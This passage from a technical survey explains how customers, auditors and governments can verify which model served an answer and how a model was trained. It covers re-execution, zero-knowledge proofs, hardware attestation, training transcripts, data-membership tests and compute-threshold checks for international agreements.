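Proofs are also easier to repair. After fixing a circuit, a provider that has kept the prompt, the seed and the committed weights can prove an old answer again, whereas a TEE can only attest to a new run.

### The honesty of the checker

Re-execution needs no special hardware or circuits, but the verifier must trust whoever does it to be honest. Little trust is needed when the model is open. If an auditor reports that a provider of Llama failed an exact re-run, the provider can publish the record and let others repeat the test. A corrupt auditor that accused honest providers or excused dishonest ones would risk exposure.

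When the weights are secret, the auditor's verdict is hard to question. The provider may also pay the auditor's fee or choose the next auditor. Hiring several auditors makes a cover-up less likely. If three auditors each had an independent 10% chance of covering up a failure, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.1%. But each extra auditor needs a copy of the weights, which gives thieves another place to steal them from.

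The auditor must also have the same weights that the provider promised to customers. A public commitment to the weights lets the auditor confirm this. Without one, a provider could give the auditor a cheaper model, serve that same model to customers, and pass every re-run.

A tolerance gives an auditor some discretion, because results near its limit can be disputed. Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider, but Xia and colleagues point out that, unlike a zero-knowledge proof, it doesn't give an outsider evidence they can check alone.

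None of the methods forces a provider to supply evidence. A provider asked about an awkward answer can blame an outage, so a contract should treat missing evidence as a failed check.

### Matching the method to the adversary

The best choice depends on who might cheat and what they control:

| Possible cheat | Suitable evidence | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller that doesn't control the model's servers | Attestation from the host | The customer reaches the wrong machine |
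| A hacker or a cloud company's employee who wants to read prompts | Attestation | A flaw in the firmware |
| A provider that saves money by serving a cheaper model from its own servers | Re-runs of a random sample | A dishonest or careless checker |
| A provider with a lot to gain from one false answer | A proof of that answer | A missing condition in the circuit |

Attestation would rank higher if server chips could resist attacks by their owners. Sakurai says Intel's older protection for consumer processors resisted the recent physical attacks, but Intel dropped it partly because of its effect on performance. As of 2026, he considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building in protection against physical attacks. The chips appear to belong to its Versal line of reconfigurable processors,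 not the EPYC line that runs protected virtual machines in data centres.

For cryptographic proofs, the most useful improvement would be a computer-checked demonstration that the circuit matches the published model and that the checking program never accepts a false claim. Customers would no longer have to trust that human reviewers had spotted every missing condition. Until then, a provider facing a high-stakes dispute could offer both a proof and an exact re-run by an independent auditor, so that a forged answer would have to get past both.

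## Whether a valid proof shows which model was used

If the equations are right and the checking program works, a proof that passes links a fingerprint, called the commitment, to a prompt and an answer. It does not establish the model's name. How much a customer can learn about which model was used depends on what the customer knows about the commitment.

### The statement behind a proof

Let c be the commitment, A the declared architecture (the layers, their sizes and the rules for combining them), x the prompt and y the answer. A verifier who accepts the proof accepts this:

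There exist weights W such that W opens c, and A with weights W gives y on x.

"W opens c" means that committing to W, with the right secret random number if the scheme uses one, produces c.

Proving only that suitable weights exist is too weak, because many sets of weights would open the same commitment, although nobody knows how to find a second one. Designers therefore aim for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that a prover who passes the check must know suitable weights. Song requires it for FlashProve-Next because the provider claims to hold a record of the computation.

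A provider can have such a record without having done the work in the usual way. If a small model drafted the answer, as in the earlier objection to activation fingerprints, the proof is still valid as long as the declared model would have chosen every token. Song accepts this as a legitimate way to speed up a server. The provider could also reuse an old answer. *Sable* calls this harmless at temperature zero, where the same prompt always gives the same text. Either way, the customer gets the answer the declared model would have given, but a valid proof is no evidence of how much computing the provider did for that request.

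The statement also doesn't tie c to a model name. *Sable* reports that FlashProve's results for Llama 4 Maverick come from a third party's 4-bit release of the weights. A customer who took "Maverick" to mean Meta's original weights would be mistaken, even though the proof would be valid. A valid proof doesn't show that W is any good either, since someone could fill the architecture with random numbers, commit to them, and prove the meaningless output.

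The verifier also has to know exactly what A is. An integer model contains lookup tables, rounding rules and other constants besides its weights. *Sable* gives these constants a separate fingerprint and warns that the server must never supply it. A server that supplied the fingerprint could choose the tables, and changing the tables changes the model even if the weights are correct.

Xia and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a valid proof does not show the provider effectively ran a model as large as it declared. A proof alone therefore doesn't justify paying more for a high parameter count. Song's system also aims to hide the number and width of the layers, so its customers might not know the declared size.

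Proofs that sample the computation establish less than the full statement. *Seal, Then Sample* does not claim that its low-coverage proofs authenticate an entire inference. With the default settings in Song, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch cheats that affect most of an answer, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model.

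### Open and private weights

With an open model, anyone can connect c to a name:

1. Download the weights from the developer.
2. Run the published program that converts them to integers.
3. Compute the commitment and compare it with c.

The comparison works only if everyone who starts from the same weights gets the same result. The conversion program in *Sable* is deterministic, and Wang computes NanoZK's commitment from weights in a fixed format. If the scheme adds a secret random number, the provider has to disclose that too. One person can do the comparison for everybody, and anyone who doubts the outcome can repeat it.

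After a match, the customer can use what others have learned about the model, including its test results. Outsiders can also examine the weights. Open weights also help with the security of the proof, because Sable's soundness analysis assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127, which anyone can confirm for an open model. For a private model, the provider would need to supply an extra proof with each release.

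When the weights are private, the customer has only a commitment to them, which is a string of characters that the provider chose. In Wang's design, the verifier checks the commitment against a model identity that the provider itself announces. *IMMACULATE* (2026) presents an auditing system for hosted models in which the provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to serve. This binds the provider to one model and keeps the weights confidential, but it doesn't show that the hashed model is the one the provider says it is.

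Suppose a company launches a model called Pro and publishes the commitment c. The weights behind c could belong to a new model that cost a billion dollars to train or to a lightly altered copy of a free one, and the proofs would pass in both cases. They show only that the same model answered each time. A hospital that tested Pro in March can still rely on its own results until the commitment changes, and the company can't secretly switch to a 4-bit copy when its servers are busy.

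Two different commitments can be to the same model, however. If each contains its own random number, commitments to identical weights look unrelated, so the company could sell one model as both Standard and Pro. An honest company may also need new commitments. *Sable* notes that each FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million texts at 24 texts per batch. The provider then has to make a new commitment, and customers of a private model can't tell whether it contains the same weights unless the provider proves that too.

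### Prompts, documents and sampling

A forward pass turns tokens into scores, but customers send and receive text. Several steps before and after the pass can change an answer even if the weights stay the same, and provers such as Wang and colleagues' zkAgent cover only some of these steps.

*Sable* lets the client detect a hidden system prompt. The statement being proved covers an exact sequence of tokens, so the client must see the whole sequence, including any system prompt, and convert the text to tokens itself. If the provider secretly adds instructions, the proof covers a longer prompt than the one the client has, and the client rejects the proof.

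Companies that keep their system prompts secret couldn't use this method. Song instead has the provider commit to its hidden prompts, templates and sampling rule together with the weights, under a single identifier. Customers then know the hidden instructions are the committed ones and can see when the identifier changes. But they still can't read the instructions, and every proof will pass even if the committed prompt tells the model to recommend the provider's own products.

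Intermediaries can rewrite requests too. *AEX* (2026), a protocol for requests that pass through several services, keeps separate fingerprints of the client's original request, the rewritten request that the service executed, and the output. A client can use them to check whether anything changed along the way, but the protocol lets a service omit the fingerprint of the rewritten request.

Documents and tool results need their own commitments. Alves and colleagues include a Merkle root for any external documents or tool outputs that a prompt refers to, so the provider can't substitute a different version of a web page in a later dispute. But if the page gave the wrong dose of a medicine, the commitment records the wrong dose. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from what FlashProve-Next protects.

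The random seed gives a dishonest provider another opening. Suppose that one in 20 of a model's answers to a question about hotels recommends a chain that pays the provider. If the provider can choose the seed, it needs about 20 attempts on average to get such an answer, and it can then prove, truthfully, that the model wrote it. *Sable* prevents this by calculating the seed r from a random number n that the client supplies:

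r = H(n, c, H(x), decoding rules)

The provider can still refuse to answer and hope for a better n next time. It would have to refuse about 19 times to get the answer it wants, so *Sable* suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt.

Providers can also cut answers short to save money. If a provider returns only the first 100 tokens of a 500-token answer, a proof that checks only whether the model chose those tokens will still pass. Sable's statement therefore requires the answer to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length. According to *Sable*, FlashProve checks neither how the answer ends nor the sampling.

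### Proof that a filter ran

Many services also run a filter over the model's answers. Proof-of-Guardrail attests that a particular open-source filter handled a given prompt and response. The hardware doesn't measure the developer's private agent, however. Jin and colleagues note that an agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter. They suggest limiting the agent to prompts, which the machine can't execute as programs.

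In the experiments, the protected program also relied on two models outside the machine. It called GPT-5.1 over the internet to write responses and reached Llama Guard 3, the filter for harmful content, through OpenRouter. The attestation therefore shows that the program requested Llama Guard's verdict from OpenRouter and handled the reply according to published code, but not that Llama Guard produced the verdict. The program can check the service's certificate to confirm that it has reached the real OpenRouter, but the verifier must again trust the service to run the requested model. Jin and colleagues leave it to the verifier to decide whether to trust such services.

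The team compared the system with an ordinary server:

| Task | Ordinary server | Protected area | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Response to the same prompts | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact-check with Loki | 16.0 s | 20.4 s | 28% |
| Response to the same prompts | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average increase of 34%, though the plain average of these four figures is 30%. Individual times varied widely, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Producing the attestation added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds.

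The protected server cost 18.5 times as much because the whole filter program and its operating system have to fit in memory. The price rose from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour, or from roughly $7.50 to $138 a month. Most businesses could afford that. Model calls cost extra in either case.

Jin and colleagues warn that none of this proves safety, because a filter can run exactly as attested and still miss unsafe content.

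### Registries, tests and attested software

A public registry can record which commitment belongs to which model. In *Sable*, the registry publishes the fingerprints of the weights and the constants when the developer releases the model. If the model is open, anyone can recompute both fingerprints, so nobody has to trust the registry. If the model is private, the registry can't check the weights, and people still have to trust the developer about which model the commitment belongs to. The registry can at least show everyone the same commitment, so that the developer can't give one to an auditor and another to its customers.

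The developer's word is often enough. Anthropic gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a different model to save money. A customer who trusts the developer but not the routing service can get c from the developer and reject any answer whose proof uses another value.

Customers who don't trust the developer need someone else to test the model behind c. The verifiable evaluations described earlier attach a test score to a commitment without revealing the weights. A score also addresses doubts about a model's effective size better than a parameter count does, because it measures what the model can do. But whenever the developer updates the model, the commitment changes and the old score no longer applies. The score also depends on the system prompt and sampling settings used in the test, so the same weights may do worse with other instructions.

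Attestation can cover more of the conditions under which an answer was produced. For a single answer, PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, records hashes of the prompt, model, tokenizer and response, along with evidence from the GPU. For a conversation, it adds a hash of the earlier messages. It has no separate entry for the random seed, but Alves and colleagues include the seed in each request, together with the decoding rules, GPU type, driver and a fingerprint of the software package.

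Hashing a large model takes time. PAL\*M took 43 seconds to produce one attested answer from Llama 3.1 8B, including 27 seconds of hashing, compared with 15 seconds without its measurements. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds with measurements and 227 without them, so a provider that keeps the model loaded can spread most of the hashing time over many answers.

PAL\*M relies on a trusted authority to supply the reference values for these hashes. Intel and NVIDIA can do this for their own components, but only the provider knows the correct hash of a secret system prompt. Attesting a machine also doesn't verify the outside services it calls, as the Llama Guard example shows.

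### Reading a receipt

Suppose a hospital uses Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model, through a hosting company. It sends a patient's record and gets back a summary with a receipt. The example receipt below uses invented values. The weights, constants, decoding rules, prompt, answer and client's number follow the statement in *Sable*. A commercial service would probably add the name, time and signature.

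| Line of the receipt | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Nothing by itself | That the weights below belong to this model |
| Weights: 7f3a…c2e1 | If the value matches the registry, the answer comes from the integer version of the published weights | That the model is good at summarising records, or that the original version would have given the same answer |
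| Constants: 90be…1447 | If the value matches the registry, the tables and rounding rules are the published ones | Anything, if the host supplied the value for comparison |
| Decoding: temperature 0.7, at most 1,024 tokens | The host followed these sampling and stopping rules | That the rules suit medical work |
| Prompt: 3,700 tokens | The model worked on exactly this text, with no hidden instructions | That the record is complete or accurate |
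| Answer: 397 tokens, ending with a stop token | The model's answer ends here, and the host didn't cut it short | That the summary is correct |
| Client's random number: d04c…8816 | The host couldn't choose the seed | That the host never refused an earlier request in the hope of a better seed |
| Proof: 134.8 MiB, valid | The weights, constants, rules, prompt, answer and random number fit together | The model's name or the time |
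| Time: 09:14, 4 December 2026 | Nothing by itself | That the host produced the answer at that time |
| Signature: the hosting company | The host issued this receipt and can't easily disown it | That the name and time are true |

The hospital can check for itself that the host produced the answer after the hospital sent its random number, because the seed depends on that number.

If the hospital used a private model instead, the receipt's line for the weights would be much less useful, because the hospital would have no published weights to compare it with. It could still compare the line with the one on last month's receipts to learn whether the model had changed.

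The receipt does not cover changes made to the answer after the model generates it. If the hospital's software removes a sentence or corrects a drug name before the doctor sees the summary, the text on the screen no longer matches the receipt. The hospital should therefore keep the original prompt and answer. It should store them as tokens, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way, and the proof is valid for only one of them.

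## Whether a developer can prove how a model was trained

A hospital can use a matching commitment to confirm that it is getting the same weights every time, but not to check whether the developer skipped half of the promised training data or used patient records without permission. For that, the developer needs evidence about training, which is much harder to produce than evidence about an answer.

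Training starts from random weights and changes them in steps. In each step, the software runs a forward pass on a batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicted them, a number called the loss. A backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. This rate of change is the weight's gradient, and the software uses it to lower the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

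A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.3 and a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 0.47. Most training software also keeps running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state, which influence later updates.

Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so evidence about the final weights has to cover every step. A small language model can take 18,000 steps, and larger runs can take far more. Each step takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone. The software also shuffles the data, so a verifier needs to know the exact order. Rounding differences, which change a few tokens in an answer, build up over a long training run until two runs that follow the same procedure end with different weights.

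The developer also has to show that it used nothing else. A customer knows the prompt behind an answer, but the weights can depend on anything the developer fed in at any step of training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

### Saving checkpoints and replaying steps

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a training record that others can replay, mainly to guard against model theft. If two companies claim the same model, only the one that trained it should have a record of how its weights developed.

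This record, or training transcript, contains copies of the weights saved at regular intervals (checkpoints), the order and hashes of the training examples, and the training settings. The developer encrypts it for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. To check part of it, the verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. For each epoch (one pass through the dataset), the verifier checks the intervals in which the weights changed most, because honest updates tend to be small and an invented checkpoint is likely to show an unusually large change.

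Jia and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, with a run of 78,000 steps. They measured errors on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently by different people. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and batches, the error was 0.96, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. When they replayed one step at a time, the error was 0.001. Forcing the software to use deterministic routines reduced the full-run error only to 0.57 and made the model more than one percentage point less accurate. Verifiers therefore have to replay short stretches, each starting from a recorded checkpoint. One checkpoint per epoch, which many developers save anyway, was enough to keep the error well below 1.

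The verifier also has to check the starting weights, because a developer could start from somebody else's finished model. A statistical test can check whether these weights look random. It detected that weights were no longer random after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and after one for the larger ResNet-50. If the developer started from an existing model, the verifier also needs a transcript of that model's training.

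Even light checking exposes most of the training data to the verifier. By the paper's formula, a verifier that replays 1% of each epoch for 200 epochs will request about 87% of the dataset.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a transcript would take at least as much computation as training the model, but later researchers found that it could take less. Proof-of-Learning is therefore no longer convincing evidence by itself, although most later systems still replay selected steps.

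### Looking for traces of recent data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces Proof-of-Training-Data, a stricter goal than Proof-of-Learning. Proof-of-Learning is meant to stop forgers who want to use less computing power than honest training would need. A developer hiding illegal data might be willing to use more, so Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand forgery by anyone with a feasible amount of computing power.

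The developer must calculate the random seed for training from the data. If d₁, d₂ and so on are the training documents, H is a hash function and r is a short number that the developer chooses, the seed is

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, r)

The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later deletes an embarrassing document from the declared list, the seed and the entire order change, so the saved checkpoints no longer match the declared run.

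Choi and colleagues test whether checkpoints fit a given order by checking for the brief overfitting that occurs when a model has just trained on a document. They subtract the loss on that document from the average loss on documents that the developer held out of training. The difference peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the document and then gradually falls.

The main experiment trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The peaks appeared where expected from the transcript. They also appeared in Pythia, a family of open models with published data orders, and were clearer in the version with a billion parameters than in the one with 70 million. The peaks were weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. Testing 1% of the documents adds about 1.3% to the computation needed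 for the original run, not counting any replays.

The same effect can reveal skipped data. Suppose 10% of the held-out documents fall below a certain level of overfitting. About 10% of any skipped documents should fall below it too, so if 4% of the supposed training documents do, the developer skipped at most 40% of them. Choi and colleagues simulated runs that skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data in a segment, and the test consistently distinguished them from honest runs. But the test gives only an upper limit on how much was skipped, so the verifier has to replay a suspicious segment to confirm the result.

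Added data is harder to catch, because the verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. In one experiment, Choi and colleagues secretly added 5% computer code to a segment of ordinary web text. The overfitting test didn't detect the addition. But the weights changed unusually far in that segment, and replaying it didn't reproduce the recorded checkpoint. They acknowledge that a developer could still add a modest amount of data to a few segments undetected, so their method can't yet detect copyright violations.

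The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can commit to the data beforehand. This is a serious limitation for current language models. For example, the research institute AI2 finishes training its open model OLMo 2 with two rounds of reinforcement learning, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026).

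### Matching the run on another GPU

Replays would be more convincing if the weights had to match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to make them match across different types of GPU. Its example is an education start-up that pays a company to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model. The scheme is "optimistic" because nobody checks the work unless the start-up becomes suspicious and hires an auditor to repeat the whole run.

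The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. This removes most differences between GPUs, but not those close to a rounding boundary. For example, if they were rounding to whole numbers, 2.4999 on the trainer's chip would become 2 while 2.5001 on the auditor's would become 3, and the two runs would diverge. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

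The team fine-tuned GPT-2 and trained ResNet-50 from scratch, using every pairing of three NVIDIA GPUs as trainer and auditor. The trainer's and auditor's weights always matched exactly. The work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

The rounding records for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, or roughly 43 gigabytes for one pass through 1.1 million tokens. ResNet-50 needed 96 megabytes per step, so its full run of 100 epochs would need about 7.5 terabytes. Nearly all of this storage is wasted, because the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. A dishonest trainer could falsify a few rounding decisions, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would give the trainer too little influence to plant a chosen flaw.

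If the final weights differ, the two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first mismatch, as in refereed delegation. A judge then repeats only the disputed stretch of training. This works if at least one auditor is honest, but an audit takes as much computation as the original training. The auditor also needs the weights and the data. Srivastava and colleagues leave distributed training across many machines to future work.

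### Proving individual training steps

A zero-knowledge proof could spare the developer from sharing weights or data with an auditor. The backward pass consists largely of matrix products, so sumcheck works for it too. If a layer computes Y = XW and G contains the gradients for Y, the backward pass computes

gradients for W = XᵀG and gradients for X = GWᵀ

where ᵀ means that rows and columns have swapped places. The update is then a multiplication and a subtraction.

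Weights are harder to handle in proofs of training than in proofs of inference, because full training changes every weight at every step and the developer can't keep reusing one commitment. *VeriLoRA*, by Liao, Wang and colleagues, reduces this problem by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which changes just a small adapter. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix. VeriLoRA proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, using lookup tables for softmax and other non-linear functions and their gradients.

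According to a comparison by Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds on an A100 to prove one training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes another 156 to 554 seconds. At these speeds, proving 1,000 steps would take about 34 to 69 hours. They say that a proof takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Taotao Wang is an author of both the comparison and the VeriLoRA paper, so the comparison is not independent.

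Gradients add to the memory a proof needs. Proving one training step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

To verify a whole training run, the verifier must know that each step is valid, that each step began with the weights from the step before, and that no steps are missing. Xia and colleagues describe another system, VFT, that combines the proofs of separate fine-tuning steps into one certificate. It takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, but its developers did not report the model's size.

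Proofs of full training have covered only much smaller networks. Srivastava and colleagues cite 22 minutes for one training step of a simplified image network with 10 million parameters on a batch of 16 images. Their own method took six seconds for the standard version of that network.

### Proving a result instead of a history

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid these costs by proving something else. The name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models, but the proof doesn't cover any training steps:

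1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss or its score on a type of task.
2. The developer commits to the finished weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts.
4. The developer proves the result that the committed weights achieve on those texts.

Because the developer commits before seeing the texts, it can't train the model on them. The proof takes the same time whether training ran for a hundred steps or a million. For a 512-token text, Liang and colleagues report 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the model's main operations, not from complete audits.

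Like the verifiable test scores described earlier, such a certificate can show that a model is good at medical questions, but not that the developer trained it on medical textbooks. A company that stole the weights from a competitor could obtain the same certificate. A customer who only wants a capable model may not mind, but a court deciding who owns the model or what data went into it needs evidence about its history.

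### Sampling blocks of a fine-tuning run

For a customer who wants evidence about the steps themselves, sampling is much cheaper than proving. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, describe AFTune, a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a secret model on their data. (They are not the team behind Proof-of-Guardrail.)

AFTune divides a training run into blocks, each covering, for example, four layers of the model over eight training steps. The provider saves the values that pass between blocks and sends hashes of them to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks, and a trusted execution environment on the provider's premises recomputes them without revealing the weights to the customer. The environment only has to hold one block at a time, so it can run on an ordinary processor while the training uses unprotected GPUs.

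Recording the values made training 18% to 36% slower for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% to 28% slower for Qwen3-14B. Larger blocks slowed training less. Storage could be a bigger burden. Fine-tuning Llama on 2,048 examples, which normally takes 63 seconds, produced 131 to 201 gigabytes of records. Even at the lower rate, a million examples would produce about 64 terabytes. Checking one block took 21 to 76 seconds.

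The chance of catching a dishonest provider depends on how many blocks it has to alter. Jin and colleagues calculated these figures for Llama, with blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider did | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped 25% of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaced 10% of the examples | 10%, only where data enters the model | 97.8% |
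| Replaced 75% of the layers in one step | 20%, at random | 79.6% |
| Changed 10% of the weights in one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Customers can therefore get much better results by aiming their checks at the kind of cheating they fear, as long as the provider can't guess their choice. Jin and colleagues advise running the checks after training is over, because earlier checks could reveal a pattern to the provider.

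AFTune's evidence covers only the fine-tuning. The provider publishes a hash of the starting model, but the customer learns nothing about how the provider trained that model. The provider also has possession of the trusted hardware that is supposed to check it, so AFTune has the same weakness as other attestation by a provider that owns its servers.

### Testing a model for traces of a dataset

A newspaper might want proof that a developer did not train on its archive. One approach, called membership inference, is to test the finished model for signs of the articles, typically an unusually low loss on a text. zkLLMPoT could prove the loss without revealing the model's weights.

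Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that such tests can't soundly prove even that a developer did use a dataset. A model may have a low loss on an article simply because the article is written in a familiar style. Interpreting the loss therefore requires knowing how often the test would give the same result for a model that had never seen the article. Nobody can find this out without training a second large model on everything except that article.

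They recommend three kinds of evidence that avoid this problem: planted texts called canaries, watermarks in the data, and long passages that the model reproduces. To plant a canary, for example, the newspaper could generate 1,000 random sentences and publish one of them in its archive. If the model was not trained on the published sentence, there is only a one in 1,000 chance that this sentence would get the model's highest predictability score.

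None of these methods can prove that a developer didn't train on the articles. If a test finds no trace of the planted sentence in the model, the developer may have filtered out the sentence and kept the articles, or the model may have been trained on the sentence without memorising it. To prove that it didn't use the articles, the developer needs a record of the data it did use.

### Searching a complete record

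With an open model, anyone can search the published training data. To find texts that OLMo 2 had not seen, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* compared candidates with all 13 parts of the released data from the main phases of training, 8.3 tebibytes in total. It eliminated 156 candidates that shared an identical passage of at least 40 words with the data. The remaining texts may still share shorter or heavily reworded passages with it. The result also depends on AI2 having released everything it used. That is easy to believe of a research institute that publishes its data, but a newspaper would dispute such a claim in court.

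*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to closing this gap. For every training step, the system records fingerprints of the weights before and after the step, the optimizer state and the batch of data. It links each entry to the previous one, so the developer can't insert a step later. It also replays a random sample of the steps, 1% in the main tests. A verifier can then ask whether a particular text appears in the recorded data.

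The system fingerprints the weights quickly by multiplying each matrix by a fixed set of random directions and hashing the results. Changing the weights without changing the fingerprint would require altering many of them, which a replay would be more likely to detect. For models with up to 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. In the tests, the method almost always detected undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model, while the overfitting test of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data.

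Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. A developer could instead concentrate it in a few steps. If the newspaper's archive contained 10 million tokens and the batches were as large as those in the GPT-2 experiment, the archive would fill about 20 of the 18,000 batches. By the detection formula, replaying 1% of the steps would catch the developer only about 18% of the time. A 95% chance of catching the developer would require replaying about 14% of the steps.

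The record also has to come from a program that the developer can't manipulate. Liu and Sharma's program runs on the developer's own machine and contains deliberately scrambled code. They make what they call an engineering assumption that the developer can't copy or alter the program. That is a large assumption in a dispute with a developer who fully controls the machine and has plenty of time. Their security proof assumes that a cryptographically secure method attests to the program, but they used scrambled code instead because it is faster. Their protection against false claims that a text was left out also requires the verifier to have access to both the training data and the model.

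### What would establish that a dataset was not used

The evidence would have to meet four conditions:

1. The run starts from random weights that the developer could not choose, or from a model with equally complete evidence.
2. Every update from there to the released weights follows from recorded data, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
3. The verifier can search all of the recorded data, or the developer can prove the result of such a search.
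4. Both sides agree on what counts as using the dataset.

Cryptographic proofs of every training step would satisfy the second condition most reliably, but they are far too slow for fully training a language model. An exact re-run by an honest auditor would also satisfy it, but would require a second training run. Replaying a sample of the steps supports a weaker claim, that the developer probably did not use the dataset in more than a certain number of steps.

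The fourth condition may be the hardest to meet. A developer could use another model to rewrite every article in the archive, then train a new model on the rewrites. A search for identical passages would find nothing, but the new model might still learn most of the same facts. If the newspaper counts this as use, the evidence has to cover the rewriting model and everything it processed.

When the concern is one person's data, a different guarantee may be enough. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model. During training, the software caps each example's influence on the gradient and adds random noise. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

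Pr[the model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model trained on D′ is in S] + δ

With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. The patient gets this protection whether or not the developer used the record. The guarantee weakens as the number of related records grows, so it would barely protect a newspaper with a million articles.

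The noise used in private training makes models less accurate, so a developer has a reason to leave it out and claim otherwise. To detect this, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, use a trusted execution environment to generate the noise, update the weights and recompute a random sample of the GPU's work. In their tests on language models, training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary private training. They say that zero-knowledge proofs can make private training more than 1,000 times slower, even for a model with 10 million parameters. Their system can miss a small number of falsified steps, but in the attacks they tried, falsifying fewer than 50 steps gave the developer little or no benefit.

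## Whether the largest training runs can be verified

Governments need evidence about training too, because some rules depend on how much computing a developer used. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and places extra duties on its developer. The United States introduced a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 2023 and revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules rely on figures developers report themselves, and that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them.

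A common estimate of the computing behind a model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

because each weight takes part in about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the EU threshold. A developer that trained the same model but reported only 4 trillion tokens would appear to have used 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold.

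An agreement between rival states would need stronger checks, because each side would fear that the other was secretly continuing restricted development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says such an agreement might have to check, among other things, whether training uses the agreed code and data.

### What rival states would have to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They divide verification into four checks:

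- Each developer's account of its declared training runs and other work is accurate.
- The declared models, data and code comply with the agreed rules.
- Known data centres do no large-scale work that their owners haven't declared.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large collection of chips spread over many sites.

A proof of training mainly helps with the first of the four checks. A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so even a perfect proof about a declared run would be of little use if the state could train another model in a hidden data centre.

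Baker and colleagues are also sceptical about the proofs themselves. They estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, according to Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A $100 million run would then cost about $50 trillion.

Their other objection is that the developer would have to reveal the model's architecture. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains why. These proofs usually show that the developer followed a public training procedure, which is written into the proof or the program that checks it. For many companies, that procedure is a trade secret.

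Instead of relying on proofs, Baker and colleagues recommend up to six layers of evidence, so that a state would have to defeat several at once:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Security flaws, and suppliers that a rival state doesn't trust |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
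| Sensors and re-execution | Power use, and repeat runs of parts of the training | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
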